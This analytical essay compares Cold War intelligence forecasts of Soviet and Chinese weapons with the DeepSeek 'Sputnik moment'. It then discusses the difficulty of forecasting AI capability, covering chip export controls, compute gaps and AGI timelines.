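| Soviet two-stage bomb | Prototype possible by 1957 (February 1954) | 22 November 1955 | At least 13 months too late | Specialists |
| Soviet long-range bombers | 500 possible in four or five years (1956) | About 135 in mid-1960, by a later estimate | Nearly four times too high | Few people, since attention had moved to missiles |
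| Sputnik | Possible in 1957 (March 1957) | 4 October 1957 | None in the date, but the satellite was unexpectedly heavy | The public and most of Congress |
| Soviet ICBM launchers | 140–200 by mid-1961 (February 1960) | 4 | At least 35 times too high | People who had believed in the missile gap |
| First Chinese atomic test | Probably after the end of 1964 (August 1964) | 16 October 1964 | At least ten weeks too late, but officials gave a public warning in September | Specialists, by the bomb's material |

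Analysts underestimated Soviet progress in some forecasts and overestimated it in others. A low opinion of Soviet science might explain why they expected the first bomb too late, and a habit of assuming the worst might explain the forecast of 140 launchers, but neither explains both errors. Mirror-imaging can cause both kinds of error, so a reader who knows that analysts are prone to it still can't tell whether to adjust a forecast up or down.

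The agencies tended to expect new weapons later than they arrived and large forces sooner. This may be because a government in a hurry can put its best people to work on one bomb, but has to weigh hundreds of missiles against everything else it wants to buy. The pattern rests on very few cases, though, and some American forecasts about China do not fit it.

### The Chinese test of 1964

In December 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that China could test a bomb during 1963. Air Force intelligence thought a test might come in late 1961, a forecast the National Security Archive treats as typical of the service's exaggerations. In January 1964, Japan's prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that China still had a long way to go, according to The Japan Times' *Japan misread China's nuclear weapons potential* (2014). Rusk replied that a test within one or two years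 would not surprise the United States.

By August 1964, overhead photographs showed a site in western China that looked almost ready for a test, but analysts calculated that the Chinese did not yet have enough bomb material. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded that a test could come before the end of the year but would probably come later. Analysts had faced a similar conflict in 1947, when Soviet orders for calcium implied more uranium than geologists thought the Soviets had. In both cases they trusted their calculation of material over signs of preparation and were wrong.

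Officials did not rely on the August judgment. On 29 September, Rusk announced that China might test a bomb "in the near future". According to NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon*, officials in Washington linked this with 1 October, the 15th anniversary of Communist rule. China exploded its bomb on 16 October, and President Johnson said in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) that it came as "no surprise".

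The National Security Archive reports that officials had expected a plutonium bomb and were startled when Air Force evidence showed that the Chinese had used highly enriched uranium. That expectation may also explain why the August calculation was wrong.

Rusk's announcement probably contributed as much to the success as the intelligence did. Eisenhower had also expected a satellite in 1957, but his government did not prepare the public for it. Rusk's warning was vague enough that he risked little embarrassment if the Chinese waited a few months.

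### Why failure may be inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts made the best-known case that surprises are inevitable. He begins by arguing that evidence is ambiguous. The calcium orders, for example, could mean that the Soviets had plenty of uranium or that their planners were too ambitious.

Analysts need some prior belief to decide what such a report means, a point the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s. Without expectations, they would have to take every rumor equally seriously. But a belief that has worked for years will also lead people to dismiss the first signs that it has become false, though they may be reasoning no worse than usual.

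Betts then argues that the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems. Worst-case analysis protects against underestimates but encourages overestimates like the 1957 forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. Leaders can ask several agencies to argue in front of them, but Betts warns in a footnote that this strengthens mistaken arguments as well as accurate ones, and that non-experts have trouble choosing between experts. The agencies tried something similar in August 1960, when they printed three possible Soviet missile programs, all far too large.

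A dissenter who is right can also lack influence because he was wrong before. Israeli commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts, citing Michael Handel, reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility in May and could not persuade his colleagues in the fall.

Reorganization has similar drawbacks. For example, centers that bring analysts from different agencies together can reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information, according to the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of Betts's 2007 book. Betts writes in the same book that experts usually predict better than other people, but not always in unusual situations. General Groves's forecasts of the Soviet bomb were an exception. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI, a newer remedy,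 to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because adequate data are often unavailable.

Betts also argues that leaders cause most major failures, often by rejecting correct estimates. This fits Sputnik fairly well, but not the Soviet atomic test of 1949, when the estimate itself was wrong.

### The reformist reply

The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) quotes Betts as writing that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures". His claim is about failures in general, so it can be true even if someone could have prevented each one, just as a country will always have road accidents although drivers could have avoided many of them.

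Several of the American errors had causes of this kind:

- In 1947, nobody with enough authority asked why two measurements of Soviet uranium disagreed.
- In September 1949, secrecy allowed ORE to go on forecasting a Soviet bomb that other officials knew had exploded.
- In 1957, the White House had no statement ready for a Soviet satellite.
- During the missile gap, Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months.

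Correcting the first and third would have had few drawbacks. The other two support Betts's argument, because secrecy protected the detection program and the pause in flights avoided a quarrel with Moscow. No remedy was available for the two-stage hydrogen bomb in February 1954, since the Soviet designers had not yet found a workable principle.

Photographs brought the greatest improvement. Satellites did more to end the missile gap than any change in how analysts argued, and overhead photographs found the Chinese test site. This only partly answers Betts, who wrote that organizational solutions cannot prevent failures of analysis and communication, since better cameras are not an organizational solution. They work best for things that exist and are large enough to see, so they help more with finding launch sites than with discovering plans.

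Many reformers assume that the necessary evidence is always there. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, agrees that accurate signals are available before every significant failure, but shares Betts's view that failures are inevitable anyway. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested the assumption on State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, before the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They used software to look for messages with unusual content and for shifts in topic, but these were not consistently more common before the failures than in earlier, calmer periods.

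The result should make reformers more careful, although it comes from only two cases and an unusual cable is not necessarily informative. The calcium was a real signal in 1947, but in early 1954 there was no signal of a workable two-stage bomb to find.

### Does the argument carry over from attacks?

Gat makes the boldest claim, that every attempt in the 20th century to start a war with a surprise attack achieved surprise. He lists 13 such wars, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The attacker's army was often in plain view, but defenders dismissed the troops as an exercise, a bluff or a precaution.

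Failed attempts may be missing from the list. Gat replies that historians know the century's wars too well to have overlooked any. But an attacker who finds the enemy alert can call off the attack, leaving no war to list. Gat accepts that attackers can wait for a better moment but still finds the unbroken record remarkable.

Avner Barnea answered him in 2025 in *Strategic Surprise*, also published by the Israeli research institute INSS. He argued that Israel had never seriously tried to reform its intelligence services, so its failures do not show that reform is useless. He also gave two examples of successful warning. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, and Israel built up its oil reserves. In 2022 the United States and Britain warned Ukraine of the Russian invasion. Neither example contradicts Gat's list, because a revolution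 is not an attack and the invasion of Ukraine took place in this century. Barnea also presented American intelligence as a model of continuous reform, though it has had serious failures, such as the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

In a reply printed with Barnea's article, Gat denied that he considers surprise nearly inevitable. He said that warning is a matter of degree. In 1973 Israeli analysts wrongly judged that Syria would not attack, but they did report its troop buildup. The Israeli army therefore increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, which he thinks helped save the territory.

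Weapons programs lack much of what makes attacks surprising. An attacker can wait until the victim relaxes, whereas the Soviets tested their bomb when it was ready. Wirtz describes what he calls Handel's risk paradox, in which a reckless attack seems so unlikely that the victim does not prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky. The paradox does not apply to the Soviet bomb, because nobody thought it reckless of Stalin to want one.

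Surprise also matters less to someone developing a weapon than to someone planning an attack. Some scholars reserve the term "strategic surprise" for cases in which someone intended to surprise the victim, which excludes the Iranian revolution. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* rejects this restriction because the victim may suffer just as much from an unintended surprise. But intent matters for prevention. Stalin wanted secrecy, but his bomb would have worked just as well if the CIA had predicted the date.

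Forecasts of weapons are easier to check than warnings of attack. A warning that leads the attacker to cancel looks like a false alarm, but the Soviets would not have cancelled their first atomic test because of an American forecast. Forecasts of large forces are harder to check, because they can change what both sides build.

What Betts and Jervis wrote about preconceptions and remedies applies almost unchanged to surprises about weapons. Gat's record of successful attacks is of very little help in judging whether the CIA could have predicted the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately.

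### If ORE had trusted the calcium

If ORE's analysts had accepted in June 1947 that the Bitterfeld calcium was better evidence of Soviet uranium than their geological survey, they would have lost their main reason for adding three years to the American timetable. Their "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 would have been close to their most likely date. Engineers usually allow for delays, so the analysts might have chosen late 1950 or 1951. Their error would have been between five months and a little over two years, instead of nearly four years.

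The calcium was better evidence of the program's size than of its timing, but it could mislead analysts about size too. They had inferred 500 megawatts of reactor power from it. Lowenhaupt later learned that the first large Soviet reactor produced only 100 megawatts, but that total power reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. Analysts who trusted the calcium completely would have overestimated the program at first and then underestimated it. Lowenhaupt thought the best clue to the program's growth was that the German designs for a calcium plant in the Soviet Union left room to double the supply of raw material, but nobody saw the importance of this in 1949.

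Evidence from Bitterfeld also could not show when the Soviets had started a reactor, or how long their chemists would need to extract plutonium. Distillation there stopped in July 1948, just after the Soviets had started their large reactor. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues concluded, probably correctly, that the Soviets had opened a distillation plant of their own, but an analyst who relied too heavily on Bitterfeld might have taken the stoppage as a sign of trouble and predicted a later date for the first bomb.

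A forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1950 or 1951 would have made it harder to justify cutting the budget for detecting foreign tests, and might have started the hydrogen bomb debate earlier. Neither result was certain, because officials had already dismissed the atomic scientists' predictions of an early Soviet bomb.

### If ORE had published probabilities

ORE could also have given a probability for each year. In July 1948, the agencies called a bomb in mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most likely. The figures below are invented but fit that estimate, though it is generous to allow any chance of a test in 1949.

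| Year | Chance of a first test that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 5% | 5% |
| 1950 | 10% | 15% |
| 1951 | 15% | 30% |
| 1952 | 20% | 50% |
| 1953 | 25% | 75% |
| 1954 or later | 25% | – |

This table would have shown a 30 percent chance of a Soviet bomb by the end of 1951. Someone deciding whether to pay for a detection system could have weighed that chance against the harm of missing a test. Barnea recommends a similar exercise for warnings of attack, plotting probability against impact. With this table on record, Hillenkoetter also could not have told Congress that he had been wrong by only "a few months".

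Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, want agencies to measure their accuracy in ways that both political parties can trust. They describe a game of "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame the agencies for missing one threat and then for exaggerating the next. Probabilities make such measurement possible. One common measure, the Brier score, works as follows:

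- Give the year in which the test happened a value of 1 and every other row a value of 0.
- Subtract each forecast probability from its row's value and square the result.
- Add up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

The invented forecast scores 1.10, which is better than the 2 a forecaster certain of 1953 would have scored, but worse than the 0.83 someone who knew nothing would have scored by giving all six rows an equal chance. Using probabilities would have made ORE's error smaller and easier to see, but they would still have been based on the same mistaken uranium figures.

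One test also cannot prove that 5 percent was the wrong number, because events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in 20. ORE would have needed to make many such forecasts before anyone could judge them. The agencies could also state their uncertainty and still be too confident, as they were with their range for Soviet launchers in February 1960.

### Hindsight and selection

The calcium is an easy clue to recognize now, and Lowenhaupt had known the outcome for more than 20 years when he accused himself and his colleagues of hubris. Before the outcome was known, they also had reports naming Leningrad, Kiev and Magnitogorsk as places where the Soviets were sending calcium or might make it. They spent what he calls "all too much effort" on the possibility that the Soviets would switch to magnesium. He thinks they were "lucky—or wise" to settle on Elektrostal as the destination that mattered.

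Jervis warned that people judge a warning by what happened next and forget that analysts "may be right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones". Ikani (2025) quotes him in *Beyond the binary* when arguing that success is a matter of degree. She separately rates the analysis, how the warning reaches leaders, and how they respond. By her method, the Sputnik warning would score well for accuracy and less well for the political response. The agencies would still get too much credit for their analysis, which they admitted rested largely on guesses.

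Ikani also points out that scholars study failures much more than successes, which attract less attention and often stay secret. This makes the causes of failure hard to identify. Historians can find a neglected clue before almost every failure, but they seldom count the similar clues that analysts neglected without harm. For example, few people would now remember the calcium if the Soviets had never found enough uranium.

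The seven cases in the first table have the same problem, because most were included for their fame. They are also not independent, since largely the same agencies made all the forecasts and the bomber forecast may have influenced the missile forecasts. Many of the old estimates are now public, so a fairer test would be to score every forecast in them that gives a date, including those about forgotten weapons.

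## DeepSeek and the comparison with Sputnik

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that performed about as well as a leading American one, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. American share prices fell, and commentators called the release a new "Sputnik moment". The comparison fits the public reaction, but the episode has at least as much in common with the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949. In both cases the United States had been trying to keep a vital material from its rival, and some Americans overestimated how well this was working.

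### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek makes large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Companies train these models by processing huge amounts of text on thousands of specialized chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek released a general-purpose model called V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the American company Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours, on superior chips, to train a model that performed no better.

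The engineers saved computing time in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one piece of text. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers and wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while exchanging data.

On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, which it had built from V3. R1 is a "reasoning model", which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had pioneered the type the year before, as Matt Sheehan explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers had an early version attempt each problem 16 times and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it how a person would reason. Its score on an American mathematics competition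 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the American company's reasoning model, and let anyone download and reuse it.

### The reaction

On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, AI companies would buy fewer of them.

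The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had written the day before that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, 2025). Later that week, Alex Rampell of Andreessen's firm presented such a moment as partly good news in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), recalling that Sputnik had woken the country up and led to a crash program and the Moon landing. He leaves out that Eisenhower initially refused to order a crash program, and his firm, which invests in technology, has an interest in calls to spend more on it.

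President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" but welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, inferred that the administration had not expected DeepSeek's rise. That may be right, but the administration took office the day DeepSeek released R1, so its surprise is weak evidence of what the government as a whole had known.

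Other commentators rejected the comparison. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) thought the comparison revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. A year later, in *DeepSought*, Siegler called DeepSeek a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", though he thought it had still taught people something.

### Who was surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin, whose 2026 paper defines strategic technological surprise, use DeepSeek as their main example. They argue that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but officials did not talk often enough with the people who followed that progress.

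They also blame a failure of imagination. China watchers did not consider that engineers short of advanced chips might write software to get more out of the ones they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but had lost interest as computing power became cheap. Observers who assumed that Chinese engineers would also rely on better hardware were mirror-imaging, much as American analysts in the 1950s had expected Soviet planners to want the same missiles Americans did.

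The claim about researchers needs better evidence than the paper provides. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), in which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says DeepSeek challenged preconceived notions about how much money and computing power a good model needs. Some experts may therefore have expected a strong Chinese model but not such a cheap one. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, offers firmer support in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that V3 should have made people take notice a month before the panic, and that his company had noticed. He wrote this after the panic, but any official or investor could have read the V3 report when DeepSeek published it in December.

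### Comparing 1957 and 2025

| | Sputnik | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Intelligence estimates and Soviet public statements | Published research, including the V3 report |
| Unprepared audience | The public and most of Congress | Investors and many policymakers |
| Public demonstration | A radio signal that anyone could pick up | A model that anyone could try or download |
| Who was first | The Soviet Union | OpenAI, by about four months |
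| Who did it | A state program | A company |
| Methods | Secret | Largely published |
| Military meaning | A rocket able to carry a heavy warhead | No particular weapon |

The first three rows support the comparison, but the warnings went to different people. The CIA had told Eisenhower that a Soviet satellite was possible in 1957, and he had judged that being second would do little harm. If Langan Riekhof and Lin are right, policymakers in 2025 had not taken in the warning at all. Closer contact with researchers might have helped them, but it would probably not have changed Eisenhower's mind. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite no intelligence estimate about DeepSeek, so it is hard to tell whether the agencies missed its progress or officials ignored their reports.

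Sputnik and DeepSeek have both been classed as cases of unexpected behavior. Sputnik surprised Americans because a country they thought backward had launched a satellite first. DeepSeek was not first in the same way, since Amodei wrote that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's model, but he did think it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the latest fall in costs.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also name China as the "perpetrator" of the surprise, in a list that includes the Soviet Union for Sputnik and Japan for Pearl Harbor. This treats a company's product as an act of state. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives their view some support. It points out that three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time, just before the Lunar New Year, and suggests that the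 government probably coordinated the announcements. But competing companies have their own reasons to announce products before a long holiday. Even if officials chose the date, that would not make R1 a government project like Sputnik.

Because DeepSeek had published so much, outsiders could check its claims quickly. American analysts could not inspect Sputnik's rocket or the factory that built it, and they overestimated the Soviet missile force for about four years. But anyone with enough computing power could run R1, and other laboratories tried its training method and got good results. DeepSeek later submitted the work to the journal *Nature*. One reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that the company "basically showed its hand" by doing so, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek still kept its training data private.

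Investors also recovered from their fright. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* reports that Nvidia's shares had since risen far above their earlier level.

The military difference is probably the largest. Sputnik's rocket was also an ICBM, and the satellite's weight gave a lower limit on the weight of the warhead the rocket could carry. Nobody could make a similar estimate from R1's score in a mathematics competition. R1 did not show that China had acquired any particular weapon, though AI has military uses, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that national security officials would be less pleased with DeepSeek than Trump was.

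### What the $5.6 million covered

Many people treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up with the United States. The V3 report states that this figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also predates R1. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's additional training, $294,000, only in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Meyer's article noted that the $6 million excluded research, but it too attributed V3's cost and December release date to R1.

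Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected:

- Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, and not billions, to train a comparable model about a year earlier.
- By his guess, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling to a quarter each year.
- V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two.
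- A model costing one-eighth as much as the American ones would therefore have been on trend.

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with what he said about Anthropic's costs. He also cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced chips worth about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the $5.6 million figure.

Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, and the rate of decline he gave was a guess. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also found nothing extraordinary about V3. Standard formulas predicted that a model of its size would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This counts against the suspicion, voiced online at the time by one American entrepreneur, that DeepSeek had faked a low cost as part of a Chinese government plot. DeepSeek probably reported the figure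 honestly, but it covered much less than many readers thought.

### Uranium then, chips now

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials wanted to cut off the supply of chips for China's military modernization and surveillance. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* traces such policies to CoCom, a committee that Western countries set up in 1949 to coordinate their export controls against the Soviet bloc.

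The United States and Britain had earlier tried to deny the Soviets uranium. Steury writes that the lack of rich ore and the curbs on equipment convinced Western analysts that they had "bottled the Soviet nuclear genie". Langan Riekhof and Lin describe a similar belief before DeepSeek, that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The Soviets made do by processing poor ore, and DeepSeek's engineers by writing more efficient software for weaker chips.

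Some of the evidence was public in the 1940s too. Time reported that a Harvard researcher had searched Russian geological literature and found descriptions of uranium deposits from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia. In the July 1948 memorandum to Truman, the CIA listed "further literature studies" among its reasons for raising its estimate of Soviet reserves.

After both the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, Americans suspected that their rival had cheated. They were right about the Soviets, who had received the bomb's design from spies. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying the models' reasoning, and the other laboratories' results suggest it didn't need to. American officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding banned chips. Nvidia has confirmed that the H800s used for R1 arrived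 before the United States prohibited their sale in October 2023, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

Those legal purchases weaken the parallel. The Soviets found and mined uranium that the West did not control, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. V3 and R1 are therefore little evidence of what Chinese companies could do without those chips. The earlier belief is also better documented, because CIA analysts wrote in 1948 that they were assuming the controls worked. Langan Riekhof and Lin described the corresponding belief about China only after DeepSeek had disproved it.

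Their figure of "at least five years" for the error of 1949 is too high. They cite the memorandum to Truman, but the memorandum gives mid-1953 as the most probable date, which implies an error of about four years.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the chip controls can cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Bresnick estimated that the controls had so far cut China's capacity for training AI by only 10 to 15 percent, and thought they might need another year or two to have their full effect. Amodei thought the important question was whether the controls could stop China from getting the millions of chips that later systems would require. He did not believe they were designed to keep out a few tens of thousands.

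Critics think the controls may have backfired. John Villasenor's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) suggests that they may be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei disagreed, crediting DeepSeek's innovations mainly to talented engineers. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he did not consider that a large handicap for DeepSeek.

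Observers also disagree about enforcement. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, concludes that it failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the present controls leak just as badly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that chip smuggling is thought to be widespread. Amodei answered that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.

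Controls can slow a rival and still mislead people forecasting its progress. The Soviet shortage of good uranium was real, but analysts overestimated the delay it would cause. Forecasters in 2024 needed to know how much the chip controls were slowing China, and Bresnick's estimate suggests they weren't slowing it very much. If Amodei's guess about falling costs was right and computing power was all that mattered, a 15 percent cut in capacity would have put Chinese companies only about six weeks behind.

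## What the cases suggest for anticipating jumps in AI capability

AI forecasters share some difficulties with the analysts who forecast the Soviet bomb. They define success in different ways, they can measure a rival's equipment more easily than its progress, and they have made large errors in both directions. The Soviet cases help less with two other difficulties. Many AI forecasters are trying to date inventions that nobody has made yet, and most of the work happens inside private companies.

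### Which event a forecast dates

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts, 23 years apart, are for different events.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the group's milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Everyone in the group thought this likely in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

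The experts were dating something with more conditions attached. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to meet all of these:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.
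- More than half of the institute's panel agree that it exists.

A company could build a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and keep it for its own use, and this would not count as AGI under the panel's definition. The panel's median estimate of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

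Definitions explain only part of the difference. Lifland and his colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would easily meet the panel's skill requirement for AGI, yet the panel's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only 25 percent, even assuming it arrives this century. Some of this disagreement may come from when the forecasts were made, since the panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts a great deal after that.

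Other forecasters use different milestones. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, require only that AI match people at most economically useful cognitive work, and they consider 2030 to 2040 plausible, or possibly earlier. Half the participants in a contest described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected machines to reach a harder milestone sooner, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

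Forecasters also have to specify whether a date is their earliest, most likely or median estimate. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Hillenkoetter exploited a similar ambiguity in 1949 by measuring the CIA's error from its earliest date and ignoring its most likely one.

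The vagueness that Gordin found in forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb is at least as common in forecasts of AI. The atomic bomb produced an explosion that everyone could agree on, but AGI may be more like the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which people dated to 1953 or 1955 depending on what they counted as a hydrogen bomb.

### Chips are not a ceiling

Computing power is the AI equivalent of uranium. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90 percent range of 36,000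 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this suggests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best models that anyone can download and found when a company's closed model had first reached the same benchmark score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking skills. The table also includes an estimate of chip production by Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

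| What is compared | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | Computing capacity | About 14 times |
| Huawei and Nvidia | Total computing power of the chips they produce | About 25 times |
| Best Chinese downloadable model and best closed models | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American downloadable model and best closed models | General benchmarks, December 2026 | 177 days |
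| Best downloadable model, also Chinese, and best closed models | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A 14- to 25-fold gap in computing power would put Chinese companies about two years behind if computing power were all that mattered and training costs fell by three quarters each year, as Amodei guessed. The measured lag is three to seven months. A forecaster who treated chip supply as a hard limit would have overestimated the lag, just as analysts who assumed the Soviets lacked uranium overestimated how long their bomb would take.

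Part of the reason is that satellite images of China show only the chips inside China, much as geologists counted only the Soviet ore they knew about. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese users rent foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s, some 12 times the capacity at Horinger. Parekh (2026), an industry commentator, also points to smuggled chips and to training on the answers of American models. He reports that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three routes in November 2026, and he expects the American lead to grow to about nine months. If the lag stays near three months, either chips matter less than he thinks or China is still getting some access through these routes.

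Computing power still matters. A shortage of uranium should have limited the number of Soviet bombs more than it delayed the first one, and a shortage of chips may have a similar effect. A company needs chips to train a model and many more to run it for millions of users. A country with few chips could build a model as good as a rival's best and still get much less work out of it.

The performance figures also need careful reading. Raschka compares downloadable models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and Amazon's downloadable model is further behind than the Chinese one. A single test can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, American and British government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models,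 according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

By late September a different Chinese company had a model that could find its own way through a complete cyberattack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model arrived five months after Anthropic announced the first one able to do this. Anyone who had judged China's ability by the July result would have been wrong within about two months.

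### Errors in both directions

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent.

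But it would be a mistake to correct for this by moving every forecast earlier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) reports that progress had been slower than in a very fast scenario Greenblatt had thought plausible, in which models would already have been completing half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again at the start of 2026.

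They have since moved much further. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

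One such miss does not prove the model wrong, since unlikely things happen, but the forecasters thought it probably was wrong and looked for the fault. Their new forecast also has a weakness. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and another of the group's methods extrapolates from Anthropic's own data. Several methods pointed to 2027 or 2028, but they rely partly on the same evidence about one company. Similarly, British and American analysts agreed about Soviet uranium in 1948 because they had worked out the figures together.

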